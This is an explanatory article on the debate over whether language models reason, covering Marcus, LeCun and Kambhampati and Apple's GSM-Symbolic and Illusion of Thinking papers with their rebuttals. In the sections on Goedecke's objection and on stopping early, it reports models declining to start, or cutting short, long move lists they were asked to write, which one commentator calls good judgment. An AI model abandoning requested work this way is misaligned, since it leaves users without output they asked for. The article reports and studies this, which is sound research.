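# Skepticism about reasoning in language models: Apple's GSM-Symbolic and "The Illusion of Thinking"

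## What the skeptics claim and what their opponents answer

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions. It writes an answer one token at a time, basing each prediction on all the text so far. LLMs solve more problems when they first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. A reasoning model is an LLM trained, usually by reinforcement learning (which rewards good outputs), to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) dates reasoning models to OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

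Researchers disagree about whether what language models do is reasoning. The skeptics' best-known evidence comes from two Apple papers, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which tested models on school math word problems, and *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which tested them on puzzles of increasing size. Much of the thinking behind these papers is older and comes largely from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun and the planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati, who give quite different reasons for expecting language models to fail.

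### Reasoning and pattern matching

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, define logical reasoning as the process by which a human or machine uses logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. The important word is "novel", which excludes both recalling a solution and repeating logical steps met earlier. Someone who has grasped how to carry digits can add thirty-digit numbers after practising only on three-digit ones, and the definition is meant to capture that kind of ability.

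In this debate, pattern matching means producing an answer by its likeness to training examples instead of by a procedure that works in every case. Mirzadeh and colleagues grant that LLMs can match fairly abstract reasoning steps as well as strings of words, but maintain that this still falls short of formal reasoning. That makes pattern matching hard to distinguish from reasoning, since a student who learns a method from worked examples also reuses steps seen before.

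The definition is also hard to apply in practice, because it concerns a process and a test mostly shows answers. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, illustrates this with the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. A good answer from the first candidate to hear it may have shown some analytical skill, but today a good answer mostly shows that the candidate studied the question bank. One way around this is to change a familiar task in a way that should not matter to a general procedure and see whether accuracy drops.

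### Generalizing beyond the training data

Marcus (1998) gave an exact version of this idea in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, describing each input to a network as a list of yes-or-no features. A new input lies inside the "training space" if each of its feature values occurred somewhere in the training examples, even if the combination is new, and outside it otherwise. He argued that the networks then popular in psychology could generalize inside this space but could not extend universal rules beyond it.

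Marcus (2003) gives a small example in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*. The training data pair 1010 with 1010, 0100 with 0100, 1110 with 1110, and 0000 with 0000. People say 1111 when asked what goes with 1111. A network that Marcus trained only on inputs ending in 0 generally output 1110.

This happens because of back-propagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's connections. A connection changes only when the input unit it starts from is active, so if that unit stays at 0 throughout training, its connections never change. The adjustment at each output unit also depends only on that unit's error, so learning to copy the first three digits doesn't teach the network to copy the fourth. Marcus objected that people draw a different inference. He did not call 1110 a mathematical mistake, since the last digit was 0 in every training case.

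A rule over a variable, such as f(x) = x, avoids the problem because it applies to any x, familiar or not. Ordinary computer programs and symbolic AI methods are built on such rules. In 1998 Marcus suggested that an architecture implementing symbol manipulation might escape the limit. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, his 2025 essay on Apple's second paper, he still hopes for neural networks that "play nicer with symbols".

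The evidence that people meet this standard is mixed. Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of syllable patterns such as "ga na ga", then tested them on new syllables. The infants looked longer when the pattern changed, which Marcus took as evidence that they had learned an abstract rule. McClelland and Plaut replied that statistical learning could explain the same data. Marcus accepts that some human learning stays close to the trained examples. When experimenters secretly altered the feedback for pointing at one or two locations, people corrected their aim mainly near those locations.

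The 1998 argument applies less directly to LLMs. It dealt with small networks and a sharply defined space. Marcus wrote in 2025 that neural networks generalize within their training distribution, the range of cases their data represent, and tend to break down outside it. But a training distribution of web text has no sharp border, and since almost every token appears somewhere in an LLM's training data, few prompts lie outside the space in the strict sense.

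Marcus had partly anticipated this reply. He trained another network to invert all sixteen four-digit binary strings (turning each 0 into 1 and each 1 into 0) but to copy only those ending in 0. It still failed to copy 1111, even though half the strings it was trained to invert ended in 1. This result makes his argument harder to dismiss, but the network was very small. Marcus conceded that networks with the right connections can represent general rules, but denied that the usual training would find those connections. Whether it does so in modern LLMs has to be settled by experiment.

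### Errors that accumulate

LeCun's objection concerns how a model writes. LLMs are autoregressive, meaning that each token they produce becomes part of the input for the next. LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, called such models "doomed". Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance of surviving one token is 1 - e, and the chance of surviving n of them is

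P(correct) = (1 - e)^n.

At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step answer has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of being correct. At 1,000 steps, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. Cutting the error rate per step tenfold, to 0.1%, raises the chance for a 1,000-step answer to 37%, so answers can be ten times as long with the same chance of being correct. LeCun wrote on his slide that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

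The algebra is correct, but people disagree about the assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is ever corrected. LeCun has become more explicit about independence. His 2023 slide does not mention it. He later called it "a very strong assumption", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, and LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, adds the words "assuming independence of errors" to the argument.

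For reasoning models, the assumption about repair probably matters most. Miranda proposes an alternative in which a model that goes off track has some chance of recovering at each step. Suppose, for example, that the model goes wrong at 1% of steps and, once wrong, recovers at 10% of them. The probability of being on track then settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, however long the answer becomes. Miranda treats it as an empirical question whether real systems follow this curve or LeCun's, and is particularly interested in models paired with an outside checker.

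Reasoning models at least write as though they can recover from mistakes. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) has a category for self-checking sentences, with "Wait, hold on, is that correct?" as its leading example. Such a sentence does not prove that the check works. But if a model abandons a bad approach and starts again, the formula's assumption that a wrong step in the chain of thought makes the final answer wrong no longer holds.

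LeCun's second complaint is that an LLM uses a fixed amount of computation on each token, so a hard question gets no more computation than an easy one if the two answers are equally long. This seems right for a model that answers at once. It is a weaker objection to reasoning models, which can write more before answering, and by LeCun's own account in the podcast, total computation grows with the number of tokens.

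LeCun wants a world model instead. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) describe it as a predictor that takes the state of the world at time t and an imagined action, and returns the state at t + 1. A system with such a predictor can set a goal, try out sequences of actions internally and use optimization to find one that reaches the goal. LeCun's 2025 slides use the example of getting from an office at New York University to Paris. The trip breaks down into reaching the airport and catching a plane, and reaching the airport breaks down into going down to the street and finding a taxi. LeCun thinks reasoning and planning consist of this process, and that predicting the next word does not supply it.

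He would train the world model largely on sensory data such as video. It would predict an abstract representation of what comes next, because nobody can predict every pixel of a scene. He calls this design the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. He argues that text carries too little information about the physical world. In the 2024 podcast he put a four-year-old's visual input at 10^15 bytes, fifty times the text used to train an LLM. In the 2025 slides he gives 1.1 × 10^14 bytes for the child and 0.9 × 10^14 for the LLM, which are so close that the comparison is much weaker. He also argues that babies learn a great deal that nobody bothers to write down, and this point does not depend on the figures.

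LeCun acknowledges systems in which a model generates many candidate sequences and a separate network picks the best, but says they are "no longer pure LLMs". If such a system reasons well, that does not contradict his claim about pure LLMs, but it makes the claim less informative about the products people use.

### Retrieval and planning

Kambhampati argues that LLMs perform "universal approximate retrieval", meaning they reconstruct likely continuations from their training data with no guarantee that the result is correct. GPT-4 solved about 30% of his group's problems in Blocks World, a standard planning test about rearranging blocks. It did far worse when the group disguised the names of objects and actions, a change that doesn't hinder ordinary planning software. Asking models to check their own solutions made results worse, because the models accepted bad solutions and rejected good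 ones. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati proposes having an LLM suggest plans and a separate, reliable program verify them.

The planning results do not hold for some newer models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks in their standard form and none in disguise, much as Kambhampati would have predicted, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better. On the four domains it did not recognize in disguise, it lost only 4, 1, 1 and 1 of the tasks it had solved in standard form. Some frontier models produced valid plans of more than 200 steps. At 99% accuracy per step, LeCun's formula gives about a 13% chance of completing 200 steps correctly, so the models' error rate was well below 1%, or they were correcting themselves, or both. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic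 Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, without any added planning method, scored about 97% on a set of tasks from PlanBench, the Kambhampati group's benchmark, that includes disguised Blocks World.

However, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning tokens on the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. Familiar names evidently help the model, even if it mostly doesn't need them.

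Kambhampati's group also objects to treating a chain of thought as a record of thinking. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues that this view is wishful and has little concrete evidence behind it. Better scores don't answer the objection, because a model could produce a valid plan by a process quite unlike the one its chain of thought describes. This is a good reason not to take the text at face value, though it leaves open what the underlying process is.

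### The case against the skeptics

Opponents can accept that LLMs learn from patterns but deny that they only match patterns. In a debate with LeCun reported by The Decoder, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind compared next-token prediction to evolution, in which the simple rule of maximizing offspring has produced great complexity. He pointed to models solving Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and to studies of their internal "circuits" suggesting that they develop pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed.

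The evidence from circuits is arguably more relevant than the Olympiad results, because the dispute is about how models reach their answers, and a new Olympiad problem can still resemble many old ones. But if a model keeps solving new problems by combining steps it learned elsewhere, it becomes hard to say what calling this "pattern matching" rules out.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) makes a more philosophical argument, that these models' imitation of reasoning counts as reasoning. It grants that they do not understand or know things in the demanding sense that involves mental states. It also stresses that reasoning models go through several stages of training designed to teach them to reason, while earlier LLMs mostly learned to predict the next word, so descriptions of LLMs as text completers fit the older models better.

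Marcus himself reports the objection that many people fail at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, when it has eight discs. He answers that we invented computers to do long, tedious tasks reliably, and that forgetting is no excuse for a machine with gigabytes of memory. This is a fair demand to make of a machine, but it concerns reliability rather than reasoning. A person who loses track after a hundred correct moves has still reasoned, and it would be odd to apply a stricter test to a model.

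Failure on a test can also have little to do with reasoning. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, quoted at length in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* (Dubach, 2025), argued that such puzzles mostly measure whether a model will follow an algorithm to the end. In his own trials, models judged that "hundreds of algorithmic steps are too many to even attempt" and did not start. If he is right, the failure is evidence of limited persistence and reveals little about whether the model could work out a solution.

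Failures can still be useful evidence. GPT-4's collapse on disguised planning problems was evidence that it relied on familiar words, because the disguise left the logic of each problem intact. By the same standard, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on disguised problems is evidence of something more general than retrieval.

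## GSM-Symbolic: school word problems with changed numbers and added details

GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K) is a public collection of more than 8,000 math word problems, 1,319 of which form its test set. The problems require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By 2024 the strongest models answered about 95% of the test questions correctly, but contamination may have inflated their scores. Because the collection dates from 2021 and is very popular, some of the questions or answers may have been in the models' training data.

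### How the test works

Mirzadeh and colleagues chose 100 test questions at random and turned each into a template to get new questions with the same logic. In one question, Sophie sets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, so the tube must have held 62 - (31 + 8 + 9) = 14 balls. The template replaces Sophie, the nephew and all the numbers with variables, and a program fills in new values that still add up.

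The researchers generated 50 variants of each of 100 questions, making 50 test sets that each contained one variant of every question. They tested 21 open-weight models (which anyone can download) with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and four models from OpenAI. Each prompt began with eight solved problems and asked the model to work step by step. The researchers set the models to always output the most probable token, except for OpenAI's o1 models, which did not offer this setting. Random word choice therefore explains little of the variation between sets.

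Other versions changed the difficulty. In one standard question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. An easier version leaves out the second price, so the answer is $36. A harder version cuts the price again, to $0.30, after 25 minutes, so the answer is $24. The hardest version also takes 25% off bills above $10, so the answer is $18.

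A final version added a no-op clause, a detail meant to leave the answer unchanged. The table gives accuracy in percent for seven of the models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | One clause fewer | Standard variants | One clause more | Two clauses more | No-op clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 85.9 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 84.4 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
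| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 79.5 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 92.5 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.4 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.9 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

### What Apple found and how it presented the results

Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower on the standard variants than on the original 100 questions. The drop was 7.9 points for Gemma2-9b-it and 0.1 for GPT-4o. Scores also varied between sets of variants. The gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. When the researchers changed only the names, average accuracy stayed close to the original score. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more and made scores vary more between sets.

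Adding clauses to the problems greatly reduced the small models' accuracy, but o1-preview did about as well with two extra clauses as with none. The researchers also trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one extra clause. It then did slightly better on questions with one extra clause and worse on questions with two. They took this as a sign that more training data would not help models reason, but a result from one small model is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

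The paper is fairly careful about causes. It offers contamination as one explanation for the drop in accuracy on the variants. It hypothesizes that models copy reasoning steps from their training data, and concludes that their reasoning "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching".

Mehrdad Farajtabar, the paper's senior author, was blunter in a thread on X on October 10, 2024, parts of which appear in BGR's *This Apple AI Study Suggests ChatGPT And Other Chatbots Can't Actually Reason*. He introduced the benchmark as a way to test the limits of mathematical reasoning. In a passage that Marcus quotes with approval in *LLMs don’t do formal reasoning*, he reported "no evidence of formal reasoning in language models" and added that changing names can alter results by about 10%. According to Futurism's *Fake It Till You Make It*, he also asked whether a schoolchild's score would vary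 that much if only the names changed.

### How much variation to expect

For a schoolchild who makes occasional slips, the answer to Farajtabar's question could well be yes. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) point out that a 100-question test gives a noisy score. Suppose a model has the same probability p of answering each question correctly, and its errors are independent. The standard deviation of its score over n questions is then

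√(p(1 - p)/n).

At 80% accuracy on 100 questions, the standard deviation expected from chance is 4 points. Among 50 such tests, the best and worst scores would typically be about 18 points apart, more than Apple observed for Gemma2-9B or Phi-3.5-mini. The real spread from chance is probably smaller because some questions are consistently easy for a model and others consistently hard.

The formula also gives the largest spread at 50% accuracy, so a fall in accuracy from 80% towards 50% would by itself widen the spread. Apple instead took the wider spread on longer problems as a sign that pattern matching was getting harder.

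Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a reasoner should solve either every version of a problem or none, depending on whether it understands the problem, so scores should hardly vary. They looked at variants with new names but the original numbers, so that harder arithmetic couldn't explain any failures. Gemma2-9b still failed some renamed versions of questions it had solved in their original form.

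Changing the names in a problem can change the model's answer, even though a name has no bearing on the sum. This is the better argument for Apple's view. The researchers accept that people also make inconsistent mistakes, but believe, without having tested any schoolchildren, that such mistakes are very rare on problems this easy.

### Do changed numbers lower accuracy?

The spread in scores between sets matters less than the average drop. Ivanova and colleagues compared each model's score on the original questions with its average on the variants, and found no statistically significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. Across model families, the researchers found weak evidence of a general decline.

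Two of those four significant results look doubtful. Apple's table lists the same average and standard deviation on the variants for Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version, although they scored 50% and 33% on the original questions. The two versions of Llama3-8b also have matching figures. This looks like a copying error, and Gemma-7b's apparent 24-point drop is calculated from the suspect average.

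Apple's own test had found significant drops for most models. It compared the average of the 50 sets with the score on the original questions, treating that score as exact. For Gemma2-9b-it, that average has a standard error of only about 0.4 points, so even a one-point gap would look significant. But the original score of 87% comes from a single run through 100 questions and has a standard error of about 3.4 points. In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions.

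The 50 sets also aren't 50 separate pieces of evidence, because they share the same templates. A model that misunderstands the bouncy-ball question will probably fail most of its 50 variants, but all those failures reflect one misunderstanding. The 5,000 answers therefore contain much less information than answers to 5,000 unrelated problems, and generating another 5,000 from the same templates would add little. However, the shared templates do allow each variant to be compared with its own original. Ivanova's test for individual models did not use this pairing, so it may have missed some real drops.

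Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) addressed both issues in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They reran 20 of the open-weight models and fitted a statistical model that gave each template its own baseline difficulty. They measured uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole templates, keeping all the variants of a question together. Before correcting for the number of tests, they found a significant effect in 8 of the 20 models. Chance alone would produce about one, so the effect is probably real in several models, but far from all of them. Gemma-7b was not among the eight, which is consistent with its entry in Apple's table being wrong.

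### Larger numbers in the variants

Even a real drop in accuracy could come from arithmetic errors. In the bouncy-ball template, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200. The original values were 62 and 14, so the template cannot produce the question it came from. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made addition errors and estimated how much the larger numbers would lower accuracy on this template. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimated chance of getting all three operations right fell from 86.6% to 82.1%, a loss of 4.5 points, which is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the estimated loss was only 0.8 points.

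Długosz and colleagues found larger integers across the variants as a whole, not just in one template. When they controlled for number size, the effect remained significant in only four of the eight models.

Apple defends its number ranges as within what the models can handle. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the variants have more three-digit answers, but report that Gemma2-9B and Phi-3-medium add and subtract numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. They also checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's written solutions and found that 98.9% were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a typical solution has four equations, the chance of getting them all right falls from about 96% to 93%, which would explain only 2 or 3 points of the model's 7.9-point drop.

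So the defence works fairly well for this model and poorly for Phi-3.5-mini. Długosz and colleagues reach a similarly mixed conclusion. In phi-2, the effect disappeared when the model wrote Python code and left the calculation to a computer, which suggests that its difficulty was with arithmetic. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation they could find was that the models were copying learned patterns. But the effect disappeared in these models too when they reworded the eight worked examples, and they could not rule out that the models were extremely sensitive to format. All the models they tested had fewer than 30 billion parameters.

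If contamination explains the drop in some models, their GSM8K scores were too high. But Gemma2-9b-it still solved 79% of problems whose exact numbers it had probably never seen. Memorized answers can't explain that result, though memorized solution steps might.

### The five small kiwis

The no-op results don't have these statistical problems. In the paper's best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

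Accuracy was lower than on the full GSM8K test by 65.7 points for Phi-3-mini, 32.1 for GPT-4o and 17.5 for o1-preview. Ivanova and colleagues, who were skeptical of most of the other results, found this decline highly significant and considered it the most interesting part of the paper.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models turn phrases into operations because similar phrases called for those operations in training. For example, a model treats a discount as multiplication whatever the context. But people usually mention a detail because it matters, so a model might reasonably guess that the questioner wants the small kiwis left out.

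How plausible this is depends on the question. One question has a customer buy ten loaves at $9 and ten muffins at $3, then asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39, which is wrong but understandable given the odd wording. Another question asks what Liam should pay now for school supplies and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview reduced today's prices by 10% and answered $261.90, and it's hard to find a sensible reading of the question that gives that result.

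Apple also showed models eight solved problems whose solutions ignored a no-op clause. If the models had only misjudged what the questioner wanted, these examples should have helped, but Llama-3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. This counts against that explanation, at least for small models. As Ivanova and colleagues noted, it also fits awkwardly with the idea that models are good at matching patterns, because the models failed to follow a pattern in the prompt.

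### Removing the ambiguous clauses

A 2026 replication tested the charitable reading more directly, on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its no-op questions, so the replicators had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses for 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, of which 945 were usable. They had GPT-5.5 label each clause as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant.

Accuracy again dropped sharply when all the clauses were included, but with only the truly irrelevant ones it fell by 0 to 2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The replicators tested the version of GPT-4o that was current when Apple's paper came out, so better models can't fully explain the smaller drop.

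Some of the exclusions were clearly justified. One excluded clause said that a later review had confirmed three of a player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which plausibly changes his points total. One clause that was kept said that an employee had taken three unpaid days off in February, but the question was about a later period.

However, GPT-5.5's audit kept only 117 of the 945 clauses (12%). Claude Opus kept 36%, and the two models often disagreed about individual clauses, though the drop disappeared under either audit. A language model may label a clause ambiguous for the same reason that the clause misleads another model, in which case the filter would remove the irrelevant details most likely to cause errors. It might have removed the kiwi clause, even though the size of the kiwis doesn't change how many there are. Nobody outside Apple knows how many of the original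 clauses were ambiguous. The replication makes it likely that ambiguity caused much of the original drop, but doesn't show how much.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) added a different set of irrelevant sentences, checked by an LLM judge, to the same 100 source questions. Its scoring gave more weight to the most heavily altered questions. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 89% on the unaltered questions to 68%. The other three models barely changed: o4-mini went from 98% to 97%, Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 94%, and the small open-weight phi4-mini stayed at about 73%. Irrelevant details evidently distract only some models, and size alone doesn't predict which ones.

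Golsefid also made some questions unanswerable. The models flagged 92% to 95% of the questions that lacked essential information. But o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini flagged only 7% or 8% of those with an impossible premise, and tended to do the arithmetic and return a number for the rest. Phi4-mini, the weakest model on ordinary questions, flagged 47%. The prompt asked for a final number, which may have encouraged the other models to give one, and the scores depend on an LLM judge that Golsefid had not checked against human ratings. Still, doing a familiar calculation for a question that makes no sense is much closer to the failure skeptics describe than subtracting a few small kiwis is.

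## The Illusion of Thinking: puzzles of increasing size

Apple's second paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested models on puzzles instead of word problems. Four of its six authors had also worked on GSM-Symbolic, and the researchers were again worried about contamination. They had noticed that models scored lower on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, than on the 2024 edition, although people scored higher. Well-known puzzles are in the training data too, but experimenters can make them as large as they like without changing the rules, and a program can check every move.

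### The four puzzles

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, the N - 1 disks above it must go to the middle peg, and afterwards they must move again to land on top of it. If M(N) is the smallest possible number of moves, then

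M(N) = 2M(N - 1) + 1, which gives M(N) = 2^N - 1.

Five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, though the rule for choosing the next move stays simple.

In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other color. This takes (N + 1)^2 - 1 moves. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs, and three when there are more. In this version of Blocks World, a puzzle Kambhampati's group had also used, the solver merges two stacks of blocks into one in a set order.

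The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the standard model DeepSeek-V3. They also tested o3-mini at two effort settings and a smaller model derived from R1. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. An answer had to list every move, and one illegal move made it wrong, but it didn't have to be the shortest solution.

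### Three regimes and a collapse

On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were more accurate, even when the standard models could spend the same number of tokens on repeated attempts. On large puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero. For Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of its attempts, and its accuracy collapsed at nine disks.

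The chains of thought also changed with puzzle size. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones, which Shojaee and colleagues call overthinking. In their printed example, Claude solves a two-disk Hanoi puzzle and then goes over the same solution six more times, partly because it flags a possible typo in the prompt's description of the goal. On medium-sized puzzles, Claude found correct solutions late, and on the largest it found none.

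As the puzzles grew, the models first wrote more thinking tokens before answering, then fewer as they approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, though they mostly had plenty of tokens left. This fall was the most surprising result, and it was steepest for o3-mini and milder for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues see it as evidence of a limit on how far reasoning can scale. In remarks quoted by The Decoder, Lawrence Chan of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, instead considers it good judgment for a model to avoid writing out thousands of error-prone steps by hand.

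### A rebuttal that began as a joke

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), argued that the failures came mostly from the design of the test. Alex Lawsen worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. According to RCR Wireless' *Anthropic fires back*, the paper's lead author was "C. Opus, Anthropic", meaning the model Claude Opus. The preprint server does not accept AI authors, so the corrected version credits Claude in a note. Lawsen supplied the main idea, ran the experiments and spotted the central mistake in River Crossing, while Claude did most of the writing.

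Lawsen later described the paper as a joke. In a passage quoted in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), he says he intended "obvious satire" and realized he had "messed up" when a researcher told him that many real conference submissions were about as good. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed it as an "error-ridden joke". Lawsen's paper did contain errors, but Apple later changed its own paper on two of the points he raised, so his objections are worth considering on their merits.

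### Running out of room

The first objection was that the answers were too long for the models to write. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Research* (2025) quotes Lawsen's original conclusion, that models cannot output more tokens than their limits allow. Lawsen had assumed that a model rewrites the complete list of moves at every step, so a model with 64,000 tokens would run out of them at seven disks, close to where Apple's models began to fail. But readers pointed out that on large puzzles models go straight to the final list. Lawsen's first version also gave a figure of five tokens per move but calculated with ten.

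The corrected version counts the list once, at ten tokens a move. The table applies that figure to several sizes.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Complete lists that fit in 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 206 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 50 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 25 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0 |

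A model could write the eight-disk solution 25 times before reaching the output limit, so the limit cannot explain a collapse near eight disks. The 13-disk solution is too long to fit within the limit, and Apple removed all sizes above 12 from its revised paper. Lawsen concedes in the corrected version of his reply that the collapse comes well before the limit.

### Stopping early

Lawsen's fallback argument is that models choose to cut long lists short. He cites @scaling01, an X user who reran the Hanoi puzzles and found a model writing, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This shows that models sometimes stop on purpose, but one quotation doesn't show how often.

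Shojaee and colleagues respond in an appendix to the revised paper with data on where the first wrong move occurs in each solution. With eight disks, it typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. With ten disks, it came around move 100 of 1,023. A list that already contains a wrong move would have failed even if the model hadn't stopped early.

A model with a small, constant risk of error on each move would also be expected to make early mistakes. If R1's 18.2% accuracy at eight disks reflects such a risk, the risk is about 0.7% per move. Accuracy would then be about 43% at seven disks, 3% at nine and 0.1% at ten, and half of all ten-disk attempts would go wrong by about move 100. So accuracy can collapse as two or three disks are added, even if reliability on each move stays the same.

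One of Apple's results doesn't fit a constant error rate. Claude sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. If models work less carefully on larger puzzles, that would explain this result and fit the fall in thinking tokens. Lawsen and Chan may therefore be right that models cut back their effort, even if most failures don't happen because the model simply stops.

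*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) separates the length of the answer from the size of the puzzle. In its Hanoi test, the puzzle always had ten disks, and the models had to write only the first c moves. The disks carried labels in random order to rule out memorized solutions. As c grew, accuracy collapsed in the same way, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors add up.

Apple's researchers doubt that random errors from the way the model picks each token are the main cause. At temperature zero, which removes this randomness, R1 collapsed at eight disks, one size earlier than before. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because there is only one standard eight-disk puzzle and a model at temperature zero gives nearly the same answer every time, so 25 answers amount to little more than one attempt. Still, if random choices had caused most of the mistakes, removing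 them should have let R1 solve larger puzzles, and it didn't.

In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues ran the most direct test of early stopping in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. Each answer was short, so there was little reason to stop early. The model still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more disks, and it used fewer tokens per request on the puzzles it couldn't solve. This is evidence against early stopping as the main explanation, though it comes from one model and ten trials per size.

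The same researchers also had two copies of the model take turns. The results were worse, with problems starting at four disks. The copies mostly obeyed the rules but moved disks back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

### Knowing a procedure and carrying it out

Apple also gave the models a procedure for solving Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy did not improve and still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, even though following a procedure should take much less work than discovering one.

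One explanation is that the models already knew the procedure. In Apple's two-disk example, Claude states it without help. Lawsen asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. He reports "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, but gives no accuracy figures and admits that he ran too few trials for a firm statistical result. Even so, the test makes it likely that the models' difficulty was in carrying out the steps. There is a separate dispute over whether writing the program counts as reasoning.

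Apple responded by repeating its test on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again found no real improvement. But the procedure it supplied is a trial-and-error search that tries each possible move and goes back after a dead end. It doesn't specify which move to make, so following it is hardly easier than solving the puzzle unaided. The second test therefore does little to answer the objection.

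*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, March 2026), a study from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, supplied a strategy that does pick out a good move in any position. In one version of the test, the model made each move in a fresh prompt that showed only the current board. In this version, o4-mini completed 14% of Checker Jumping puzzles with 11 checkers of each color (143 moves) and none with 12 (168 moves).

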